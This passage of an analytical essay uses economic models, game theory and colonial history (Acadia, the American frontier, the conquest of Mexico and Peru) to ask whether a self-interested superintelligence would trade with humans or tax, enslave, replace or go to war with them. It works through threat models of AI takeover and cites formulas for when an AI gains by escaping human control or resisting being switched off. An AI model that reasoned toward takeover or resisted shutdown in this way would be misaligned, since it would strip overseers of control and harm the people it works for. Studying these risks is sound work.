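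If R is rising, greater patience doesn't keep an AI taxing for much longer. An AI with a discount factor of 0.9 would stop taxing when R passed 3.33, and one with a discount factor of 0.99 would stop at 3.94. If R grew by 10% a year, the more patient AI would wait less than two years longer. If R doubled every year, it would wait about three months longer.

People could try to save themselves by offering higher taxes. If they raised T from 4 to 6, a patient enough AI would keep them until R reached 6. But they need to keep enough to live on, which limits how much they can offer.

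Patience can even make an AI more likely to seize the mine. Suppose seizing it requires spending 12 on robots, which leaves the AI 2 worse off in the first period, and the robots then earn it 6 a period. The AI will seize the mine if its discount factor is above 0.75. A less patient AI will keep taxing because the robots take too long to pay for themselves. Thompson warns that training AIs to care only about the near future could backfire, since a short-sighted AI steals more. That warning is sound for an AI that can't replace people, but a short-sighted AI may be safer than a patient one if replacing people requires a large investment.

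*A Note on the Extinction of Renewable Resources* (Cropper, 1988) shows something similar for natural resources. A sole owner, who has no need to fear that someone else will take the rest of the stock, can still sometimes profit most by harvesting a species to extinction. If the species needs some minimum population to survive and starts out with few enough members, this can be true however patient the owner is.

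The extension also weakens Thompson's conclusion that the worst outcome occurs only if humans cannot punish the AI, humans cannot leave, and the AI is impatient. If the replacement return is at least as high as the tax, the AI's patience no longer protects anyone. The ability to leave doesn't either, because the AI can run the mine without the people who left. Only punishment would still deter the AI, but Thompson's second, third and fourth cases assume that nobody can punish it.

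### How patient would an AI be?

Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Almost all of its existence lies in the future, so it should care about the future more than a mortal ruler does. This is plausible, but an AI's willingness to wait also depends on what it could do with the resources now.

Suppose the AI's own economy doubles every year. A tonne of zinc invested today would be worth two tonnes next year, so even an immortal AI would value a tonne next year at only half a tonne now. More generally, if its investments grow at a rate g per year, its effective discount factor is at most 1/(1 + g). In the monopolist example without robots, a growth rate above 50% a year brings the discount factor below 0.67, so the AI seizes everything.

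Binder estimates that a robot economy could in principle double in one to two years, which corresponds to an annual discount factor between 0.5 and 0.71. The AI would seize the mine if doubling took one year but tax it if doubling took two.

Zinc might not be what limits the AI's growth, in which case having more of it now would be less valuable. The AI would become more patient when the boom eventually ended, but people would benefit only if they had kept their property until then. Taxes that grew as fast as the AI's investments would solve the problem, but a human workforce probably could not double its output every year.

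### Paying for goods that do not exist yet

Thompson's last case is an AI that gets only one chance to take from people, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same zinc. It has no future tax revenue to protect. He argues that people could still get it to trade by refusing to produce anything until it pays them.

*Trading with Bandits* (Leeson 2007) uses the reports of about 20 European travellers to study caravans in west central Africa in the late nineteenth century. The caravans obtained ivory, rubber and beeswax from villages far inland and took them to the coast of Angola. A typical caravan had 70 or 80 people and was often better armed than the villages it visited, partly because the caravans controlled the supply of guns. Some caravans robbed the villagers, but there was also a great deal of trade, and by the end of the century legitimate exports from the interior were worth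 nearly $4 million a year.

Leeson argues that credit made much of this trade possible. Villagers kept little in stock, leaving the rubber in the forest and the tusks on the elephants. A caravan that wanted more had to pay in advance. It usually paid with goods that villagers soon used up, such as alcohol and tobacco, so it could not take the payment back later. Some traders waited months or years for delivery. A trader who had paid in advance also had a reason to keep the villagers alive and to stop other caravans from robbing them.

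In Thompson's version, humans first decide whether to produce a large stock of zinc or only enough for themselves. The AI then steals from them, trades with them or ignores them. It gets S from stealing a large stock, E from trading, I from ignoring people, and s from robbing people who produced only enough for themselves, where S > E > I > s. If there is a large stock, the AI steals it. If there isn't, it can pay now and receive the zinc later, which is worth βE, where β is its discount factor over the time until delivery. It does this if βE is at least I. For example, if E is 6 and I is 3, it pays in advance when β is at least 0.5.

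Thompson calls this the bleakest case and says it leaves people worse off than the monopolist would. But his payoffs suggest that people do better here if the AI is patient, because it pays for the zinc and they get their best possible outcome, whereas the monopolist pays them nothing.

The better outcome depends on a different assumption about the value of trade. Here trading is worth more to the AI than robbing people who have very little (E > s), while for the monopolist it is worth less (s > E). If the monopolist's ranking applied here, the AI would never pay in advance. Thompson argues that people who deliberately produce very little leave almost nothing to steal, so the AI gains more by doing something else. This seems reasonable if their stocks are tiny, but it would not apply to a town with a power station, which has more to take.

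People might also fail to deliver. Once paid, they could skip the digging. In the model, the AI would then seize what they had. This threat deters them only if losing those things would be worse for them than doing the work, yet the arrangement depends on their having little to lose. Caravans sometimes solved this problem by seizing people. One of Leeson's sources describes a trader who recovered a chief's debt by taking ten men and ten goats.

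### Withholding from an AI that can coerce

Villagers could keep rubber from caravans by leaving it in the forest, but they couldn't protect their own labour that way. Leeson finds that credit was "not especially effective" as protection against caravans that wanted slaves. Travellers' accounts from the first half of the nineteenth century rarely mention credit agreements. The agreements became common in the second half, after slave trading was abolished in Angola in 1836, as ivory, rubber and wax became more important and slaves less so.

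Villages whose wealth was mostly in people and livestock could not reduce their stocks so easily, so they asked caravans for tribute before trading. Patient traders paid it because they expected to gain more from trading, and this helped make up for what impatient ones stole. But a caravan that preferred stealing could ignore the demand, so tribute was a kind of insurance and did not stop the raids.

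Leeson also limits his model to raiders who come and go. An AI that could stay and supervise people could also threaten them until they produced. Suppose miners under guard would dig zinc worth 8 to the AI, and feeding and guarding them would cost 3, leaving it 5. Paying free miners in advance would yield 6 on delivery, which is worth 5.4 now if β is 0.9, so the AI would pay them. If better cameras cut the cost of food and guards to 2, coercion would yield 6 and the AI would use force.

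People could refuse to work even under threat, and the AI would get no zinc from miners it had killed, but somebody has to refuse first. Olson points out that in a society of a million, a typical person who acts for the common good bears the whole burden of doing so and gets about a millionth of the benefit. A miner who defied the AI might die so that others could have better terms. Keeping stocks low is much easier, because each household does it to protect itself and needs no agreement with its neighbours.

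Withholding is therefore a fairly good defence against an AI that wants finished goods and can't supervise the people who make them. It doesn't protect things that already exist, such as land, power stations and computers, and it protects zinc still in the ground only while the AI can't mine it itself.

### Enslavement

Thompson treats enslavement as a version of the monopolist case in which the AI owns people's output and pays them no wage. He argues that a self-interested owner would have no reason for gratuitous cruelty, since mistreated people produce less.

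The argument is valid, but it rules out only unprofitable cruelty, and an owner would provide the education and healthcare that Thompson expects only if they were profitable. Suppose a course of education costs 30 and raises a worker's output by 4 a year for 40 years. Those gains are worth about 35 to an owner with a discount factor of 0.9, who will pay for the course, but only 16 to an owner with a discount factor of 0.8, who won't. Similarly, an owner would treat an injured miner only if the miner's future output were worth more than the treatment cost.

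The AI would have little reason to look after people who could no longer work. It might do so if expecting care in old age made other workers more productive, but it might find it easier to lie to them about that care. It might also benefit from some cruelty. If punishing one person frightened a hundred others into working harder, the extra output could exceed the loss of that person's work.

Slavery is also worthwhile only if captives produce enough beyond their own subsistence to justify guarding them. According to Olson, hunter-gatherers had little or no incentive to keep slaves because their captives could not produce that much. A broad survey of ethnographic accounts supports this, finding almost no references to slaves among the simplest societies but many among more advanced farming ones. An AI could probably watch people using far fewer resources than human guards need, so enslaving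 them might be worthwhile even if each person produced very little more than they consumed.

But the AI would still compare its slaves with machines. If a worker produces 10 a year and costs 6 to feed and guard, the AI gains 4. Once robots using the same resources would earn it more than 4, it loses by keeping the worker. Enslavement is therefore most likely while an AI has enough power to control people but too few robots to replace them. After that, the AI has no self-interested reason to protect its slaves, free them or let them keep their land.

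### Better uses for the AI's attention

Thompson's best reply to the threat of replacement is a footnote about comparative advantage. Even an AI that could mine zinc better than people might have more valuable uses for its attention, such as designing tiny machines or working on interstellar engineering. It would then gain more by leaving the mining to people and taxing what they produce.

In the extension, the replacement return has to be net of the opportunity cost of the computing and robots that the AI would use in the mine. Suppose an AI-run mine would produce 7 a period, but the computing it needs would earn 5 elsewhere. The replacement return is then only 2, and an AI with a discount factor of at least 0.75 would rather collect 4 in taxes. If the computing could earn only 1 elsewhere, the replacement return would rise to 6, and the AI would replace the miners however patient it was.

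The defence is therefore strongest when computing and robots are scarce, as they would probably be just after a hard takeoff in software. The AI would have many valuable uses for a limited number of chips, and it would still need people to do physical work. The defence weakens as the AI builds more chips and robots, since it would eventually have some to spare for mining.

Running a mine also wouldn't take much of the AI's attention. Once the AI had designed a good mining robot, a small program could run each one. The relevant comparison is therefore between mining and other uses of the program's chip and the robot's motors. Thompson instead compares mining with the hardest problems a superintelligence could work on.

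Finally, the footnote is about labour, but people also use land and energy. An AI too busy to mine zinc might still want the fields that feed the miners. Covering those fields with solar panels would take very little of its attention. The electricity could run more chips, which would give the AI more attention for mining.

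## What happened when much stronger societies met weaker ones?

European settlers in North America faced a choice much like the AI's. They wanted land that other people held, and they could either buy it or fight for it. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) analyze this choice using the economics of legal disputes, in which each side decides whether to settle or go to court. They try to explain why settlers and Native Americans went to war more and more often if both preferred agreements to violence.

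### The raid-or-trade model

If both sides agree on how a war would end, they can divide the land as the war would have divided it and save the cost of fighting. Candela and Geloso (2020), in *Trade or raid*, restate the model as an equation for each side's surplus from trade:

S = CF − GF − CT

CF is the cost of fighting, GF is the gain from fighting and CT is the cost of trading. The equation makes most sense if GF means what a side expects to win by fighting beyond what a treaty would give it. The sides can trade if the sum of their surpluses is positive, because a side that gains from a treaty can offer the other better terms.

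Suppose settlers and a tribe both claim the same 100 acres, and both expect a war to leave the settlers with 70 and the tribe with 30. Each side would also lose the equivalent of 20 acres by fighting, or 15 by negotiating. A treaty with the same 70/30 split would therefore leave each side the equivalent of 5 acres better off than war. The table changes one of these invented numbers at a time.

| What changes | Settlers' surplus | Tribe's surplus | Result |
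|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5 | 5 | Treaty gives settlers 70 acres |
| Both sides expect settlers to win 90 acres | 5 | 5 | Treaty gives settlers 90 acres |
| Settlers expect to win 80 acres, but the tribe expects them to win only 65 | −5 | 0 | War |
| Negotiating costs each side 25 | −5 | −5 | War |
| Taxpayers bear the settlers' cost of war | −15 | 5 | War |

If taxpayers pay for the war, the settlers will accept a treaty only if it gives them 15 extra acres, but the tribe will give up at most 5 to avoid fighting, so they fight. The war wastes 40, while a treaty would have wasted only 30, but the taxpayers have no part in the decision.

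Greater strength does not cause a war in this model as long as both sides recognise it. If the settlers could win 90 acres instead of 70, the tribe would give up the extra 20 by treaty.

### Treaties and battles

Anderson and McChesney counted treaties and battles with Native Americans by decade. According to the journalist John Tierney, whose summary appears in Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War the number of battles soared while treaties stopped. The Independent Institute, a think tank, cites their work when it says that the United States had paid about $800 million for Native American land by the twentieth century.

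They give two main explanations for the shift, according to Shawn Regan's *Raiding and Trading in the American West* in The American Conservative. In the East, most tribes farmed land with clear boundaries that other tribes respected, so settlers knew whom to buy from. Plains tribes followed the bison and found it harder to enforce their claims, which made negotiating more difficult.

The other explanation is the standing army. Settlers who wanted land once had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. After the country had a permanent army, they could lobby Washington to seize the land, and taxpayers bore the cost. Officers and generals also had their own reasons to fight, since battles brought officers promotions and helped generals justify a large force. Regan quotes General Sherman, who complained in 1866 that he could not see how to "make a decent excuse for an Indian war".

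Before then, the government had reason to restrain settlers. Thomas Jefferson wrote in 1792 that a war over a few intruders' settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth, and that he would rather send troops against the intruders. George Washington sent troops to evict settlers from tribal land, according to *Governing the united states and tribal rights*, but more kept coming.

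The record of the overland trails also suggests that people who would bear the risks of fighting themselves mostly avoided it. Christianity Today's *Don't Circle the Wagons*, a review of a book by the historian Michael Tate, reports that from 1840 to 1860 Native Americans killed 362 emigrants and whites killed 426 Native Americans, mostly in small skirmishes or after misunderstandings. But the emigrants were passing through, and settlers who stayed to farm had more to fight over.

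### What a treaty was worth

*US Treaties with American Indians a Product of Power Differential in the 1820s* (Spirling, 2014) uses a computer to compare the language of about 600 treaties from 1784 to 1911 and places them on a scale from less to more harsh. The terms became harsher in the 1820s, as the United States grew stronger relative to the tribes, while treaties still far outnumbered battles. The model predicts both harsher terms and continued treaties when one side becomes stronger and both know it.

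Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, likewise concludes that the government used its military strength to lower the price it paid for land. *Settler colonialism coercion and activism* (2020) uses this point to criticize Anderson and McChesney, whose model explains when negotiations give way to battles but leaves out the violence and coercion that came before the negotiations. Under their model, a sale counts as trade even if settlers ruined the tribe's crops before offering to buy its land.

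Some treaties were barely agreements. In 1835 a small group of Cherokee signed a treaty giving up the nation's land in the Southeast. The nation rejected it, but the army later forced the Cherokee to move west. Candela and Geloso cite an estimate that the removal cost the US government 3% of a year's US output. Georgia's settlers still gained, because they got the land and other people paid most of the cost.

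These findings weaken the case that the standing army was the turning point. Tierney dates that army to the war with Mexico in the 1840s and Regan to the years after the Civil War. Both dates are too late to explain the harsher treaties of the 1820s. The army is a better explanation for the battles, but railways, the move onto the Plains and settler population growth came at around the same time. The army also shrank for about a decade after 1867, while the fighting continued.

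Treaties also disappeared partly because the law changed. Congress ended treaty-making with tribes in 1871, after the United States had ratified about 368 treaties, according to American Indian's *1871*. The government kept acquiring land through other kinds of agreement, statutes and presidential orders. Spirling finds little evidence that the change made much practical difference to the tribes, who by then had little leverage.

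### Furs and marshes in Acadia

Trade lasted much longer in Acadia, on the Bay of Fundy in what is now eastern Canada. French colonists arrived in 1605 and lived beside the Mi'kmaq for about 150 years with almost no violence. The Mi'kmaq hunted and trapped, and the Acadians sold their furs to Europe and New England in return for cloth, tools and food. Like the rubber that African villagers left in the forest, the furs were hard to steal in advance because somebody first had to find and catch the animals.

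The Acadians also avoided competing for land by draining coastal marshes with earth dykes and leaving the wooded uplands to the Mi'kmaq. Candela and Geloso estimate that the Acadians produced at least 66% more per person in 1701 than the colonists in Quebec, so a lack of anything worth stealing does not fully explain the peace.

Candela and Geloso argue that the fur trade alone can't explain the peace in Acadia, since violence was frequent in regions such as New York and Hudson Bay, where the trade was more than 20 times as large as in Acadia. They think peace held because Acadia had almost no government, so colonists who attacked the Mi'kmaq would have had to do the fighting and bear the losses themselves. In Quebec, by contrast, the French Crown sent 1,200 soldiers in 1665 to defend a colony of 3,215 people.

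Suppose a raid costs $3,000 and wins 100 colonists land worth $1,000. If the colonists pay for the raid, each loses $20. If 100,000 taxpayers share the cost, each colonist gains nearly $10 and each taxpayer loses three cents, which is too little to be worth protesting.

This is a plausible explanation, but the balance of power probably mattered too. In 1671 there were only about 500 Acadians, and the Mi'kmaq probably outnumbered them by at least four to one. By 1755 the Acadians had grown to 16,000, six or seven times the number of Mi'kmaq, but they still had no army, and the Mi'kmaq knew the country better. So for much of the period, the Mi'kmaq were not facing a much stronger society.

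After 1755, the Mi'kmaq faced settlers who mainly wanted land and had a government behind them. New Englanders wanted the Acadians' farms, and British forces deported at least 7,000 Acadians. London had disapproved of the plan but ended up paying for it. The new settlers took village sites for farms, shipyards and lumber mills. Furs were as hard to steal as before, but they no longer protected the Mi'kmaq. The seizures didn't make the region rich. Its economy stagnated for decades, partly because the people who knew how to maintain the dykes had been deported.

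### Mexico and Peru

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell in 1521. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro, with fewer than 200 men, captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa. A few years before Cortés landed, the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean, usually with around a thousand European soldiers. The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo treats these conquests as precedents for AI. He argues that a small force can take over a region thousands of times its size without an overwhelming technological advantage.

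Kokotajlo thinks the conquerors succeeded partly because they were better at strategy and diplomacy, having learned from earlier conquests. Before he had read much of the history, he guessed in *Predictions questions about conquistadors* that guns mattered less to Cortés than steel armour, horses and steel weapons, though he gave his full ranking only a 20% chance of being right. Cortés also found allies among the Aztecs' enemies and subjects, especially the city-state of Tlaxcala, and these allies may have made up 98% of his army.

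The role of cunning in the conquest may be exaggerated. Much of the evidence comes from the Spaniards themselves, who had good reason to overstate their own cleverness and, as Gardiner points out in *The Aztec Empire*, presented the conquest as a just war.

Historians such as Alfred Crosby put much more weight on disease. Smallpox reached Mexico in 1520 and killed the emperor who had succeeded Moctezuma. In Peru, an epidemic probably killed Atahualpa's father, whose death set off a civil war between his sons shortly before Pizarro arrived. Kokotajlo replies that disease did not help Albuquerque. He adds that even if disease had destroyed 90% of an empire's strength, a force that conquered an empire 10,000 times its size would still have beaten one 1,000 times its size. This calculation assumes that strength falls in proportion to population. A society that loses most of its people may also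 lose its chain of command and food supply, so its strength could fall much further than its population.

Both accounts imply that an AI wouldn't have to defeat humanity as a whole. It could offer one country weapons or money to attack another, as Cortés did with peoples who hated the Aztecs. The Tlaxcalans received privileges for their help but also became subjects of Spain.

### Land or labour

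The stronger side's aims seem to have mattered more than its strength. The Spaniards wanted silver and tribute and needed people to provide them, so they kept the population under their rule and forced many people to work, often in deadly conditions. After the British East India Company gained the right to tax Bengal in 1765, it too profited from the inhabitants' work, much like Thompson's taxing monopolist.

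Settlers in the United States wanted farmland and could work it themselves. Their numbers grew from under 3 million in 1780 to 38 million in 1870, so there was always somebody ready to move in when a tribe left. The settlers had much to gain from replacing the inhabitants, whom they removed in most places.

An AI without robots would be more like the Spaniards in Peru, and one with enough robots would be more like the American settlers. An AI could acquire those robots much faster than a population of farmers could grow.

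### Who pays and who objects

An AI that fought with its own machines would use up its own resources. By Anderson and McChesney's reasoning, this should make it more careful than settlers who could have Washington pay for their fighting. It also wouldn't fight for promotions or glory. However, the United States already had an army after its wars with Mexico and the South, so using it against the tribes required less extra spending than raising a new one. An AI that had built drones to guard against rivals could likewise use them against a town with few additional resources. Or it could persuade a human government to pay for the force, and taxpayers would then fund it as they did when the army took land for settlers.

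Some people in the stronger societies objected to how the weaker ones were treated. Winter's *Conquest* describes how Bartolomé de Las Casas, a Spanish priest who had seen the conquest of the Caribbean, wrote an account of its massacres in 1542. The Spanish Crown issued laws against the worst abuses that year, but colonists in Peru rebelled and the Crown withdrew some of the laws. Such objections sometimes reduced the harm but rarely stopped it. An indifferent AI might face no dissent from its own side, because its copies would presumably share its goals. It would also feel no affection for humans, whereas the Acadians and the Mi'kmaq married one another and mixed their languages. Conquerors did enormous harm even though they were capable of sympathy, so in this respect history is probably too optimistic a guide to what an indifferent AI would do.

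### Allies, time and better contracts

Tribes in North America had more leverage while European powers competed for their help. The Encyclopedia of the Great Plains explains that colonial powers made treaties because they lacked the strength to defeat the tribes, and that after 1812, as the settler population grew, the United States had a buyer's market for land. By 1786, the Haudenosaunee, the Cherokee and many others had formed an alliance. Such alliances take time to build, and the Aztecs had only two years. Japan had longer after American warships arrived in 1853. It accepted unequal treaties at first, but used the following decades to build a modern army and industry, and no Western power conquered it. A hard takeoff to superintelligence would leave people with less time than the Aztecs had.

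An AI would also be much better at making agreements than settlers were. It could speak every language, map a boundary to the centimetre and stop its own machines from crossing it, whereas the US government could not control its squatters. It might forecast a war so accurately that neither side would misjudge its chances of winning, provided people believed the forecast. In the model, these advantages make war less likely.

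Easy negotiation does not make the terms better for the weaker side. Suppose an AI and people are dividing 100 acres, and negotiating uses no resources. Everyone expects the AI to win 99 acres in a war, but to lose the equivalent of one acre by fighting. The AI can get 98 acres' worth by fighting, so it will accept no treaty that leaves people with more than two.

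## Would a bargain hold once the AI no longer needed humans?

A treaty that left people with 2% of the land would at least spare them a war, if the AI kept to it. The raid-or-trade model assumes that both sides will keep their agreements. Political scientists don't make that assumption, because broken promises are one of their main explanations for wars that leave both sides worse off than a deal would have.

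### Fearon's puzzle

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational governments ever fight if, as in the raid-or-trade model, a deal would spare both sides the losses of a war.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein (2025), in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, sets out Fearon's model with two sides, A and B, that want the same pot of resources. A would win a war with probability p, the winner would take the whole pot, and the fighting would destroy a fraction d of it. A can therefore expect p(1 − d) from war, and B can expect (1 − p)(1 − d). Both do better than this if A's share under a deal lies between

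p(1 − d) and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − d)

If each side is equally likely to win and a war would destroy a fifth of the resources at stake, each can expect 40% of the original total from fighting, so both would prefer any split between 40/60 and 60/40. The width of this range always equals the fraction the war would destroy.

Fearon's first explanation for war is hidden information. As with the settlers and the tribe, the range of deals that both sides prefer to war disappears if they disagree enough about who would win. If a war would destroy a fifth of the pot, that happens when A puts its own chances of winning more than 25 percentage points higher than B does. The sides could compare what they know, but each has a reason to bluff, and revealing some strengths destroys them. If an AI proved it could shut down a power grid by describing the flaw it would use, engineers would know what to repair.

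Goldstein expects humans and AIs to misjudge each other unusually often. An AI's score on a multiple-choice test doesn't show how likely it is to win a war, humans and AIs have no earlier wars with each other to learn from, and many people may never accept that an AI could win one. But he is writing about AIs of roughly human-level power. A superintelligence could probably forecast a war with people quite accurately, so humans would make most of the mistakes.

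The second explanation, the commitment problem, applies even if neither side is mistaken. Both sides would prefer a particular deal to war, but one can't trust the other to keep it.

### A deal that neither side can secure

In this invented example, humans and an AI have 100 units of resources to divide each year for two years. A war in the first year would destroy a fifth of the resources in both years and give the rest to the winner. A war in the second year would destroy a fifth of that year's resources and give the rest of them to the winner. The AI has a 10% chance of winning a war in the first year and, if there is peace that year, a 90% chance in the second.

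| Outcome over two years | Humans | AI |
|---|---|---|
| War in the first year (expected) | 144 | 16 |
| The best peace humans can count on | 128 | 72 |
| A deal that both would prefer to war | 150 | 50 |

If humans attack now, they have a 90% chance of winning 160 units, which gives them an expected 144 units. If they wait, the AI might let them have all 100 units this year. But next year the AI could expect to win 72 units by fighting, so it would accept no less, and humans would get at most 28. Waiting would therefore give humans at most 128 units, which is less than 144, so they attack.

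Both sides would prefer the deal in the last row. The AI would get 50 instead of 16, so it would promise this year to accept only 50 next year. But next year it could get 72 by breaking the promise.

The deal fails because the jump is so large. If the AI's chance of winning rose only to 60%, humans could get up to 152 by waiting, so they would keep the peace. When the future is long and both sides are patient, humans gain from attacking only if the AI's chance is about to rise by more than roughly 25 percentage points before the sides can next renegotiate. A rise from 10% to 90% would therefore cause a war if it happened in a single step, but not if it happened in eight equal steps. Goldstein cites a similar finding by Fearon, that rational sides may be able to avoid war by bargaining during a shift in power if the shift is continuous.

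A hard takeoff is nearly the opposite of a continuous shift in power. An AI that became far superhuman in a month would probably gain all of that power between one round of talks and the next. Humans might not notice in time to attack, in which case there would be no early war and the AI would keep to the old deal until it was strong enough to replace it.

A slower transition would avoid the war, but humans would still lose income. By the end of the eight steps, they could get at most 28 of every 100 units.

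### Bargaining over power itself

Some deals are harder to reach because they would shift the balance of power. Goldstein's examples are an AI's right to improve itself and a switch that lets humans turn it off. If humans allow the AI a little self-improvement as a compromise, it will be a little stronger the next time they bargain. Similarly, an AI that accepts an off-switch will be weaker in later bargaining. He compares this to the dispute over the Golan Heights, where holding the high ground would have given either side a military advantage in any later conflict.

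Goldstein also worries that a war with AIs would be hard to limit. Human armies often spare cities or refuse to use certain weapons because they expect the enemy to do the same. An AI may have no cities or civilians to protect, and its data centres may be inside human cities. He suggests capping the growth of AI capabilities and perhaps giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica, so that both sides would at least have a border to respect. A cap would address the commitment problem directly, but only if people imposed it before the takeoff.

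Goldstein leaves out AIs that are dramatically stronger than humans. He argues that such an AI would lose so little in a conflict that models of war no longer apply, just as they don't apply to people who step on anthills. Deals are still possible under the formula in this case, but, like the treaty over 100 acres, they would leave people with almost nothing.

### Could trade keep the peace?

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and Goldstein propose a way to make peace more valuable to both sides. They start from current law, which treats an AI as its developer's property. A company whose AI shares 40% of its goals would rather have one that shares 80%, so it has a reason to switch off or retrain the one it has. Like Omohundro's chess robot, the AI has a reason to resist.

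In their basic game, each side either attacks the other, trying to disable it permanently, or ignores it. The payoffs are illustrative, and the humans' payoff is listed first.

| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful, and 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks. Both therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would each have gotten 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

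Salib and Goldstein consider several legal remedies. Threatening to punish the AI adds little, because it already expects humans to switch it off. A right not to be switched off would make humans worse off by as much as it helped the AI, and humans couldn't credibly promise to honour it as AIs became more capable. A contract not to destroy each other couldn't be enforced, because the side that was destroyed couldn't sue.

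"AI Rights for Human Safety" recommends letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as corporations can. People might then pay an AI in computing power for a cancer cure. A court can enforce a deal of that size, and both sides gain from it. Starting a war would mean losing the gains from billions of future deals like this, so both sides would have a strong reason to avoid one.

If future trade added 2,500 to each side's payoff from mutual peace in the table, peace would be worth 5,500, more than the 5,000 from a surprise attack. Neither side would want to attack a peaceful partner, though each would still attack if it expected the other to. If trade added only 1,500, peace would be worth 4,500 and the dilemma would return.

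The proposal depends on how much an AI expects to gain from people. Salib and Goldstein think the gains could last longer than many expect, because humans may keep a comparative advantage even after AIs surpass them at everything. Humans may indeed keep one, but it can be worth less than the food a person needs, and an AI would not give up much to preserve it.

An AI that expects ten more useful years of trade can also trade for ten years and then attack. People who foresee this face the same choice as in the two-year example. As Mohseni notes, Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable AIs, which "may simply not need anything from humans" and may risk nothing by attacking them. Their proposal is a sensible way to reduce conflict with moderately powerful AIs, but it would not restrain an indifferent superintelligence that had nothing left to gain from trade.

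### When a takeover pays

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates how much an AI would pay to escape human control. The AI earns one unit of reward per step, and at each step there is a probability q that humans will switch it off permanently. It can instead take over immediately at a one-off cost C, after which nobody can switch it off. With a discount factor of δ, takeover pays if

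C < δ/(1 − δ) − 1/(1 − δ(1 − q))

The first term on the right is the value of a secure future that begins one step from now, and the second is the value of continuing under human control. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% shutdown risk per step, they are 99 and 50.25, so the AI gains from takeover if it has to sacrifice less than about 48.75 steps of reward. A less patient AI would sacrifice much less. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a 10% risk, the limit is 3.7 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5 and a 50% risk, the AI would not take over even if it had to sacrifice nothing.

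Saklakov assumes that a takeover always succeeds, which may make it look far more attractive than it is. If failure meant permanent shutdown, the AI in the first example would need a better than 51% chance of success, even if the attempt itself did not reduce its resources. Good defences could therefore deter an AI that his formula predicts would attack.

He also assumes that the cost of takeover stays the same, so the AI has no reason to wait. The cost would probably fall as AI improves. An AI facing a cost of 60 steps today might cooperate until the cost dropped below 48.75.

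In this model, the AI's only motive for takeover is to avoid being switched off. With no shutdown risk, it would lose one step of reward by taking over, even if the takeover required no other sacrifice, so a credible promise never to switch it off would prevent a takeover. An AI that wanted humans' resources would have a second motive. If taking over raised its reward by half, it would give up as many as 48.5 steps of reward to do so, even with no risk of being switched off.

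Saklakov concludes that no peace is stable if the AI would benefit from taking over, because people who understand its incentives will try to shut it down first. That conclusion holds only if they recognise those incentives in time and still have a working off-switch. A hard takeoff could prevent both.

### What exchange can secure

Humans could lose almost everything under a peaceful bargain, so Mohseni compares the bargain with the pre-AI baseline, which is how well off humans were before the AI existed. In the model, humans and an AI divide one unit of resources. Humans get a share x and the AI gets the rest.

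Two values of x matter. The first, x_h, is the share of resources that makes humans as well off as they were before AI. Human welfare is 1 − e^(−sx), where s is the productivity of the resources humans hold. Before AI, humans had all the resources and s was 1. If AI makes resources ten times as productive for them, s is 10 and they need only a tenth as much to be equally well off, so x_h is 0.1.

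The second, x̄, is the share that humans need in order to keep supplying the labour, institutions and infrastructure that the AI uses. If they get less, the AI's output per unit of resources falls to a fraction θ of what it was. This fraction, the AI's independence, ranges from 0 if the AI can produce nothing without humans to 1 if it doesn't need them.

Exchange can keep humans above their baseline, with an AI that cares nothing for them, only if

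θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

To see why, let κ be the AI's capability, meaning its output per unit of resources at full productivity. With all the resources, the AI would produce κθ on its own. In partnership with humans, it would give them a share x of the resources and produce κ(1 − x). It gains from the partnership only if x is less than 1 − θ. But x must be above x_h to restore the baseline and at least x̄ to keep humans working. If x_h is 0.1 and x̄ is 0.05, exchange can meet both requirements only while the AI's independence, θ, is below 0.9. At 0.95, the AI would give up at most 5% of the resources, half of what humans need to restore the baseline. If x̄ were 0.2, the limit on θ would be 0.8.

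The condition does not depend on how capable the AI is, because a more capable AI produces more both with humans and without them. Trade could therefore still benefit humans just after a hard takeoff in software, while the AI lacked the robots to replace them.

### Bargaining power

The condition shows only that a good bargain is possible. Whether humans get it depends on bargaining power, which in this model includes patience, speed and the ability to commit to a position.

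An AI with nearly all the bargaining power would give humans either their disagreement point (what they would have if bargaining failed) or just enough to keep them working, whichever was better for them. With s at 10 and x̄ at 0.05, keeping them working requires a welfare of only 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI. Humans would accept this if a conflict would leave them with only 0.32. They could accept it even if the AI depended on them completely, because they would fear what followed a refusal.

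Mohseni tested about 16,000 combinations of assumptions. A mutually beneficial bargain existed in 62% of them, but humans got one in only 37%. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose and are not probabilities. In an illustrative transition where bargaining power shifts quickly to the AI, humans fall below their baseline long before the AI can manage without them. This happens when the AI's independence is only about 0.34, although a mutually beneficial bargain remains possible until about 0.67.

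Competition among AIs for human partners would raise the human share, but never above 1 − θ, since no AI would give more for people's help than it was worth. Competition among humans would lower the share. Like the two towns with zinc mines, suppliers who can undercut one another end up with only their disagreement point, so only those who control a chokepoint have leverage.

In one of Mohseni's examples, 5% of the population controls the computing supply chain. This group stays above its baseline without any care from the AI until the AI's independence reaches 0.92. Everyone else needs the AI to care a great deal about them when it is only half independent, because the example gives them less bargaining power and more to lose from a conflict. If they matched the controlling group in both respects, they would need no care at that stage either.

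### The threat of damage

Humans also have leverage if they can impose costs on the AI. Let γ be the output that the AI would lose in a conflict, as a fraction of what it could produce with all the resources at full productivity. Humans can then stay above their baseline only if

x_h < 1 − θ + γ

For a fully independent AI, this means γ must be greater than x_h. If humans need a tenth of the resources, they must be able to destroy more than a tenth of the AI's potential output.

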